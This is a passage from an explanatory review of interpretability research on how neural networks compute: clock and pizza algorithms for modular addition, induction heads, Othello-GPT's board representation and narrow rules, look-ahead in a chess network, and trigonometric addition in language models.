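In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the network lead to a different method. For addition modulo 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention heads always give both numbers equal weight. The ordinary transformer adds angles as described above, which they call the clock method. The altered one can't use attention to multiply, and it learned what they call the pizza method.

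For example, on a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, which is exactly opposite. Both 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 equal 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can average the two points and check which line the result is near. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

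In coordinates, the average of the two points is

cos(θ(a−b)/2) · (cos(θ(a+b)/2), sin(θ(a+b)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that it may point the opposite way. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. The MLP layer can do so approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from its neurons. The resulting score for a candidate c is

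|cos(θ(a−b)/2)| · cos θ(a+b−c).

The second factor is the clock score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the method fails when they are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the trained network. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula only 75%. With that circle alone, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed on pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The clock network got 100% right with three circles.

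The pizza network resembles a bag of heuristics because it combines several flawed rules that make up for each other's errors. But these rules all use the same formula, each with a different k, unlike rules that each cover a special case.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this account doesn't explain how the MLP layer doubles angles. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for all possible inputs.

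Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm depended on its width and on how strongly it could use attention, and some networks appeared to mix the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had neat circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

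### A common template and a common core

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the different methods produced by small changes to a network are versions of one algorithm. This would count against the idea that training just finds whatever works. The paper compares the methods to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

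This exact procedure can't work for 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on one circle. The nearest neighbours of 13 are 5 and 21 on the circle for k = 14, and 55 and 84 on the circle for k = 35, so these two groups have only 13 in common. Real groups are wider, so the network needs more circles to single out one answer.

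They tested the idea on clock-type and pizza-type transformers and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. Nearly all neurons in the first layer followed simple waves. They could replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. This makes the untidy cases in the earlier study less worrying, since the first layer can still work with waves when the token entries don't form neat circles.

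The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the experiments by McCracken and colleagues matched this prediction. Doubling the modulus makes a full addition table four times as large but adds only a fixed number of frequencies. The researchers don't know how many neurons each frequency requires, so the theory doesn't yet fully explain the network's size.

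The template covers both the clock, which works on every pair with one circle, and the pizza, which fails on opposite pairs. So the two can be the same algorithm in outline but differ in their details. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that both types of network approximate the same map from two angles to one and differ only in the intermediate steps.

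All of this work relied on researchers already suspecting that they would find waves. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) used a method that doesn't assume any particular algorithm. It looks for directions in a network's activity that vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. A small set of these directions is a core if keeping only that set preserves the network's accuracy and removing it reduces accuracy to about chance.

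Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. In each one, a core formed at the same time as the late jump in accuracy on held-out pairs. Schiffman fitted a rule for how the core's activity changes when the answer goes up by one. After the jump, but not before it, this rule was a set of rotations. The rotations differed across the three networks, as in the earlier experiments.

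When training continued for ten times as long with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the networks used nearly all 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the jump, the cores remained compact. Weight decay causes this growth because it penalizes the squares of the weights. The penalty is 1² = 1 for one rotation of strength 1, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for ten rotations of strength 0.1. A network can therefore store a very short rule in many redundant copies, so the number of active parts is a poor guide to how simple the method is.

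Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In each model, a single direction controlled whether the verb agreed with a singular or a plural subject, and reversing it made the model use the wrong form. This is good evidence that each model uses one internal variable for many sentences. It doesn't show how a model identifies the subject, which could still depend on many narrow rules.

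### One modulus and a table of 113 rows

The modular-addition network is general only within narrow limits. It has tokens for the numbers from 0 to 112 and can't accept 113, and a different modulus requires a new network. The held-out pairs are new combinations of numbers it was trained on. Each number occurs in 225 of the 12,769 pairs, about 68 of which were in the training set. The network could not have learned where to put a number on the circles if that number had never occurred in training.

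A general algorithm only has to cover a class of inputs, in this case all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network learns to handle this class after training on less than a third of the pairs. Its method is compact and reuses its parts heavily, but works on far fewer inputs than the addition taught in school. The network can apply its formula to only one modulus, although the formula works for every modulus.

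A second complaint, that the method starts from a lookup table, is accurate. The table has a fixed row for each of the 113 numbers, and the network needs a matching set of 113 on the output side. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe the attention score that a head gives each number as "just a lookup table". However, the rows don't contain any sums. The row for 55 gives its position on five circles, and the network uses that row in all 225 pairs that contain 55.

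Unlike arbitrary facts, the rows also depend on one another. The row for 56 has to be the row for 55 with every circle turned by one more step, or the sums would be wrong. Like school addition, the network combines a procedure with a short table, so it doesn't need a table listing the sum of every pair.

### Copying in language models

The objection that modular addition has an unusually neat solution is harder to answer. The answers wrap around, so circles suit the task, and mathematicians already had the formulas that the researchers needed to recognize the method. Few of the tasks people give language models have this kind of structure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took much manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. The experiment shows that networks can do more than store answers, but it provides little evidence about how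 often they do.

Training also won't necessarily find a solution just because it is neat. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point about the waves in modular addition, and argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training should produce them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also tries to follow two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished method. Researchers were still working on this question three years after they found the algorithm, even though modular addition is the best-understood case.

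A better reply is that language models themselves contain a simple general procedure for copying. Suppose a story mentions a dentist called Michael Quill and later repeats "Michael". At "Quill", an attention head in an early layer adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Quill" and raise its score as the next token. Researchers call this later head an induction head.

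The procedure doesn't require the weights to associate "Michael" with "Quill". Beckmann and Queloz call it content-agnostic because it works equally well for famous names and random sequences of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which would never occur in training, and the same few heads can handle them all.

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they form abruptly early in training. Olsson and colleagues also found that ablating these heads removes most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). The formation of induction heads can look a lot like grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue repeated sequences and limited it to 512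 examples, it memorized them first and generalized only later. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and found that changes along just three dimensions of its weights accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

Later experiments confirm that language models depend on these heads, at least for artificial sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance when the researchers switched off all their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. But removing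 the MLP layer next to the strongest head did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70m, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. The two-step account therefore describes only part of what these models do when they copy.

Real models also carry out the procedure imperfectly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion weights on random sequences that repeat once. A perfect copier would get the whole second half right at any length. Ordinary models could copy almost any token, but they became less reliable as the repeat moved further from the original, even at distances within their training range.

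Copying is only sometimes the right way to continue a text. "San" may come before "Francisco" in one sentence and before "Diego" in the next. An induction head that makes "Francisco" a more likely prediction after every later "San" applies a general copying procedure, but this is a narrow rule for predicting the next word.

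## The case that networks accumulate narrow rules: Othello and chess

Small networks find a compact solution to addition modulo 113. The board game Othello has a compact solution too, since a short program can replay a game and list the legal moves. But Othello-GPT, the network studied most closely on this task, seems to work largely through hundreds of narrow rules. It also keeps an accurate internal record of the board, so people on both sides of the debate cite it.

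### What a list of moves leaves out

Othello uses an 8 × 8 board. In these studies' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so B4 is directly below A4. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. To be legal, a move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour.

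An Othello record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. Suppose it begins C5, C4, D3. White's C4 traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white, and black's D3 turns it black again. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although it doesn't appear in the record. To find the legal moves from such a list, a system has to work out how each move changed the discs already on the board.

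A person would do this by updating a board after each move. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't make 60 updates one after another and has to reconstruct the position another way.

### Training on 20 million games

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained this network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network learned to predict the next move. The input didn't indicate that the squares formed a grid or that discs had colours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

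There are about 24.6 million possible sequences of ten moves, more than the number of training games, so most new games soon differ from every game in the training data. To test memorization more directly, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

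A table of move sequences can't produce that result. However, C5 is still played later in many of the remaining games, and different move orders can lead to the same board. The test therefore doesn't show whether the network learned the rules of Othello or many facts about small parts of the board.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, was wrong for at least 20% of squares. A slightly more powerful probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong for only 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong for at least 25% of squares on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the low error rate depended partly on what Othello-GPT had learned in training.

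To check whether the network uses this information, they chose one square and adjusted the network's activity after the fourth layer, and after each later layer, until the probe read a different disc there. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit, when the network's predictions still fitted the old board, and 0.12 with it.

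The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for these whole positions during training, so it must be deriving its predictions from the edited board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done surprisingly badly because of their labels. They replaced black and white with "mine", for discs of the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's discs. With these labels, a linear probe correctly identified up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black and white.

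Suppose the network stores a number s for each disc, which is 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when s × t = 1. A linear probe can add s and t but can't multiply them, while a two-layer probe can approximate the product. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the other colours would be right about 76% of the time, close to the linear probe's accuracy on the black and white labels.

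The new labels also made editing much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added one list of numbers to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the residual stream, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

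But the network doesn't always seem to work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder check may be enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task. Edits to the internal board still changed late-game predictions correctly, so the network was still using it.

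In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu found the same linear representation in transformers of different sizes, including one with a single layer and a single attention head. The representation became stronger as they added layers.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, so legal play replicates well across different designs. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3–6%.

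Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that would make one model's internal activity resemble another's, and reported similarities from about 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier "mine" and "yours" probes. That seems doubtful, because they compared models trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, the models trained on random games still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time. Two models can also have similar activity because they process the same list of moves, without sharing a complete board.

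### A rule for one column

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has an internal board, but not how it computes the colour of each disc. In 2024, Lin and colleagues traced parts of this computation and found many rules that each apply to a small area of the board.

The best example is a rule about A4, a square on the top edge of the board. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It assumes that A4 captured discs down its column. Captured discs count as "yours" because they now belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

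*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note behind the study, explains how the network does this. A neuron in the second layer activates when A4 is played and changes the record for the three squares below. A first-layer neuron blocks the second-layer neuron if B4 is still empty. Attention heads supply information about whether B4 was played earlier.

The assumption is often wrong, because playing A4 can capture discs along the top row or a diagonal without capturing any in the column. In 13 of a set of 50 games, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours" after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was still "mine", but the neuron shifted it towards "yours" anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake in all seven games, by the fifth layer at the latest.

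This neuron doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The network seems to need separate neurons for different places, where a program would use the same instruction for every column and direction. Even in the position that the note examines most closely, the rule explains only 20% to 25% of the change in one square. Two other neurons with similar effects also contribute.

Lin and colleagues also followed the probe readings from layer to layer and found that the readings for many squares changed several times before settling. They would expect this if the network were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right.

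### Patterns that make a move legal

Once the network has a board, it must find the legal moves. A move is legal if it completes at least one pattern, consisting of an empty square, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Counting every square, direction and length of line gives 1,036 patterns. (Of these, 76 belong to the four centre squares, which are filled from the start, so no move ever uses them.)

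Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no test and measured how well it did with the F1 score. If precision p is the share of the neuron's active cases in which a pattern is present, and recall r is the share of cases with a pattern in which the neuron is active, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

Across 60,000 board positions, 610 of the network's 16,384 neurons each had an F1 score above 0.99 as a detector of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. A score of 0.99 requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.98. A neuron that is always active has a low score because its recall is perfect but its precision is poor.

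Neurons of this quality in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%. If the total includes the 76 patterns that cannot occur in play, as the count suggests, coverage of the remaining patterns is higher.

A neuron that detects a pattern doesn't necessarily affect the output, so Lin and colleagues switched these neurons off. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect fell mainly on the expected move but was small, so other parts of the network probably support the same moves.

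In the last layer, switching off pattern neurons instead raised the probability of the move by 15% on average. These neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. The training games consist of randomly chosen legal moves, so the best prediction gives each legal move the same probability, however many patterns support it.

Other neurons, which Lin and colleagues call clock neurons, respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. A corner can't be a legal move at the start of a game, because all the discs are near the centre, but it is more likely to be legal later. A neuron that favours corners late in the game is therefore useful on average, although it doesn't indicate whether a particular corner is legal.

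Lin and colleagues' best guess was that Othello-GPT is just a bag of independent heuristics. They could not rule out a single succinct algorithm working alongside them, because they had closely examined only some of the network's parts and had not accounted for all of its behaviour.

### Two further tests

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could be about the state of a square, the last move, or whether that move had flipped a disc. Each tree was limited to four questions in a row, so it could describe only fairly simple rules.

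In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had trees that explained more than 70% of the variation in their activity. The rest may follow longer rules or do something that doesn't reduce to rules about squares. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

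They also tested whether a neuron matters for the pattern its tree describes. For each playable square, they took two patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and compared the effect on positions containing only that pattern with the effect on positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
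|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The last comparison was stronger for squares further from the centre, at 7.7% against 0.76%. The trees therefore identify neurons that matter for particular lines on the board. But in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that their analysis is missing other mechanisms.

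*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis project, is less favourable to the account based on neuron rules. Maar first studied the attention heads, most of which attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's. He proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This approximation gave the same colour as the attention layers for 81.8% of the occupied squares. Copying colours forward is a more general operation than a rule for one column, although different heads handle different regions of the board.

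Maar then tested a set of narrow rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. He found neurons that seemed to follow these rules, switched off all the others, and checked whether the network still marked the right discs as flipped. In the earlier layers, the network did no better than with every neuron switched off. It did better only in later layers, where he had left many neurons on.

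Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He notes that he tested only one specific set of rules and that his code may have contained a bug. The test was also demanding, because the selected neurons had to perform the task on their own. If the network combines many weak contributions, a partial list of its rules could be correct and still fail the test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that each rule has its own neuron than against a bag of heuristics.

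### An accurate board built from narrow rules

An internal board and a bag of heuristics are compatible explanations because they concern different parts of the process. The probes and edits show what information the network has and uses, while the neuron studies show how it obtains and uses that information. In the early layers, a rule such as the one for A4 changes the record of a few squares. In later layers, a pattern neuron reads a few squares from the same record and raises the score of one move.

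Singh and colleagues found good evidence that the rules share one record of the board. A linear probe at the end of the sixth layer read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After they deleted the directions that the probe used, a newly trained probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three options, so there was no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

This arrangement also explains why the network can find the legal moves after its record of the board is edited to show an impossible position. No game reaches such a position, but each line on it occurs in many ordinary games, and a neuron that checks one line doesn't depend on whether the rest of the position is possible. If the network had a reliable detector for every usable pattern, it would find the legal moves on any board that its record contained. Success on unfamiliar boards is therefore compatible with a list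 of narrow rules.

In the two-part essay *LLMs and World Models* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts, based on the neuron findings, that Othello-GPT has a world model in the full sense. By this she means something compact and abstract that captures how a situation works and supports predictions about new cases. She thinks a large collection of local rules can produce the right moves without being such a model.

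Li and colleagues use a less demanding definition of a world model, as an understandable model of the process that produced the training sequences, and regard the board representation as evidence of one. Singh and colleagues describe rule-like reasoning "grounded in an internal linear world model" that coexists with less interpretable computation. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish tracking a changing state of the world from discovering a compact circuit that connects many facts. Othello-GPT clearly tracks the state of the board, but the evidence that it has discovered such a circuit is much weaker.

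If a world model is an internal representation of the situation that a network uses to produce its outputs, the edits are very strong evidence that Othello-GPT has one. Mitchell's point is better understood as a claim about how the network computes and uses the board. She has good evidence for that claim, though the attention heads Maar describes and the neurons Singh and colleagues couldn't explain may perform more general operations.

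The network's design may also favour narrow rules. In a transformer, a layer can't use what later layers computed for earlier moves. So when Othello-GPT computes which discs the latest move flipped, it can't start from a completed version of the previous board, and has to work with partial information and correct mistakes along the way. Whether many such rules working in parallel could count as an algorithm is a separate dispute.

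The network's size may also matter. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this is far more than the game requires. A smaller network might not have room for so many separate rules and might have to share more of its computation. We therefore can't tell from Othello-GPT alone whether networks generally tend to learn narrow rules or whether this one did so because it had capacity to spare.

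### Chess

Chess is a harder test because pieces move in different ways and the legality of a move can depend on a distant threat to the king. Li and colleagues took their approach from a 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of chess moves. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and behaved as if it were tracking the board, but the researchers didn't look for a representation of the board inside the network.

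In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and edits to this internal board changed its moves accordingly. The model also represented the players' skill, which helps with prediction because weak and strong players choose different moves. Adding the direction for high skill to its activity increased its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. These results extend the board findings to real games, but they don't show whether the model computes the board with narrow rules.

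Playing well may require looking beyond the next move, which Othello-GPT never had to learn because its training games were random. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a transformer trained to choose good moves. Unlike Othello-GPT, this network receives the board directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its usual search program. They used positions with a single best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. Patching showed that the network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on activity at the destination square of the player's second move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones.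 A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

A rule that matches a familiar pattern to a good move can work without representing the move after next. The findings are therefore evidence that the network doesn't choose its moves only through such rules. But the study used positions that favour look-ahead, and the network could have separate mechanisms for different kinds of tactics, so the study doesn't show that one general search procedure handles every position.

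Cruz (2025) followed this up in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. Similar internal mechanisms seemed to handle moves at different distances, as one would expect if the network reuses a general operation. But how much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

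## Addition in language models: separate rules or one shared method

Othello-GPT and the modular-addition networks each learned a single task, but language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. Two teams studied addition in largely the same language models and reached conclusions that sound opposite. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models use a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the models use a form of the clock method, which adds numbers by adding angles.

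### Rules in individual neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =". The two numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and the researchers used only problems whose answer was also a single token. Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right, while GPT-J, a model from 2021, got 23%.

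To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity on another, random problem, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them were important for all four arithmetic operations, and each copied one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position. The middle and late MLP layers then produced the answer at that position. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

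The researchers checked this circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by comparing the score of the correct answer with that of the top-ranked token. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough.

They then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found several kinds of rule:

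| Kind of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so subtracting them gives 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

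For 226 − 68 = 158, a range rule for 150 to 180 and a digit rule for a 5 in the tens place both apply. Each raises the score of 158 slightly, and many such contributions together make it the top answer. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers rather than raising the scores of particular answers.

An automatic procedure assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The procedure was fairly lenient, since it could assign a rule to a neuron even if up to 40% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly didn't fit the rule. The researchers wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

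The ablations are better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and generally by less on the others. The model still answered most problems correctly because other rules supported the same answers. So for each problem, the researchers also switched off the neurons that best matched all the rules that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons a given problem depends on, which would be surprising if the model stored each answer separately.

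The model's mistakes don't seem to come from missing rules. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the rules during the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest saved version with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. Switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage. They found no sign of a competing mechanism after step 23,000, but Pythia could have memorized sums before then, as the modular-addition network did early in its training.

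### Approximate size and exact remainder

Range rules and remainder rules complement each other, because range rules give the rough size of an answer and remainder rules narrow down its digits. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the same combination in GPT-2 XL, which they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74% of held-out sums right. Its best guess, which they read off after each layer, was often within ten of the correct answer well before it was exact.

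Some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, while others did so for all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers. These scores form waves when plotted along the number line. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, a wave with period 10 picks out numbers with a particular last digit, and waves with very long periods indicate approximate size. Fourier analysis breaks a pattern down into such waves.

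The short waves depended on pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of network on sums from scratch, it used only the long waves and was less accurate. When they gave it the token entries of a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums. The token entries of many pretrained models contain waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so models seem to learn from ordinary text a layout of the numbers that helps with addition.

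### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that these waves are parts of a single shape. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With smaller numbers and a different prompt, GPT-J now got 80.5% right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%.

According to their account, the activity at a number's token contains nine coordinates. One is the number a itself, on a straight line. The other eight are the pairs

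cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. If the period is 10, the staircase has ten steps per turn and 46 is directly above 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

To add 36 and 59, the model adds their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The total is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The line is still necessary to distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

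In principle, the model could add using the line alone, but it would have to read positions on the line very precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers and tried adding along it. The line fitted closely, with an R² of 0.997, but this method got less than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Small errors matter much less on the circle with period 10, where neighbouring numbers are 36° apart.

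In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix for addition. They changed the first number in a sum, then restored the original activity at its token. Restoring all of the activity raised the original answer's score by up to 8.34. Restoring only what the helix captured raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a generic nine-number summary of the same activity. When they fitted the helix to the numbers in shuffled order, restoring it had no relevant effect. Deleting the helix from the activity did roughly as much damage as deleting all of the activity. Together, these results are strong evidence that GPT-J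 does use the helix for addition.

The evidence for the calculation itself is weaker. When Kantamneni and Tegmark set all but a selected set of about 1% of GPT-J's neurons to their average activity, the model still got 80% of the test sums right. Replacing the input to each selected neuron with a mixture of waves fitted to it, using the helix's periods, preserved about 75% of the performance. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one, although they suspect the layers use the same trigonometric formulas as the modular-addition network. The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

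The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. The final scores contain a strong wave with period 10, which also raises the scores of numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer. A general tilt towards smaller numbers explains why the low errors are more common. Forgotten carries do not seem to be the cause, because they would make answers ten too low only when the last digits add up to ten or more, and errors of −10 were no more common for those sums.

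### 36 + 59 in a Claude model

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLP neurons with units called features, which are easier to interpret. The resulting diagrams describe the replacement model, so the researchers check them by changing features in the original.

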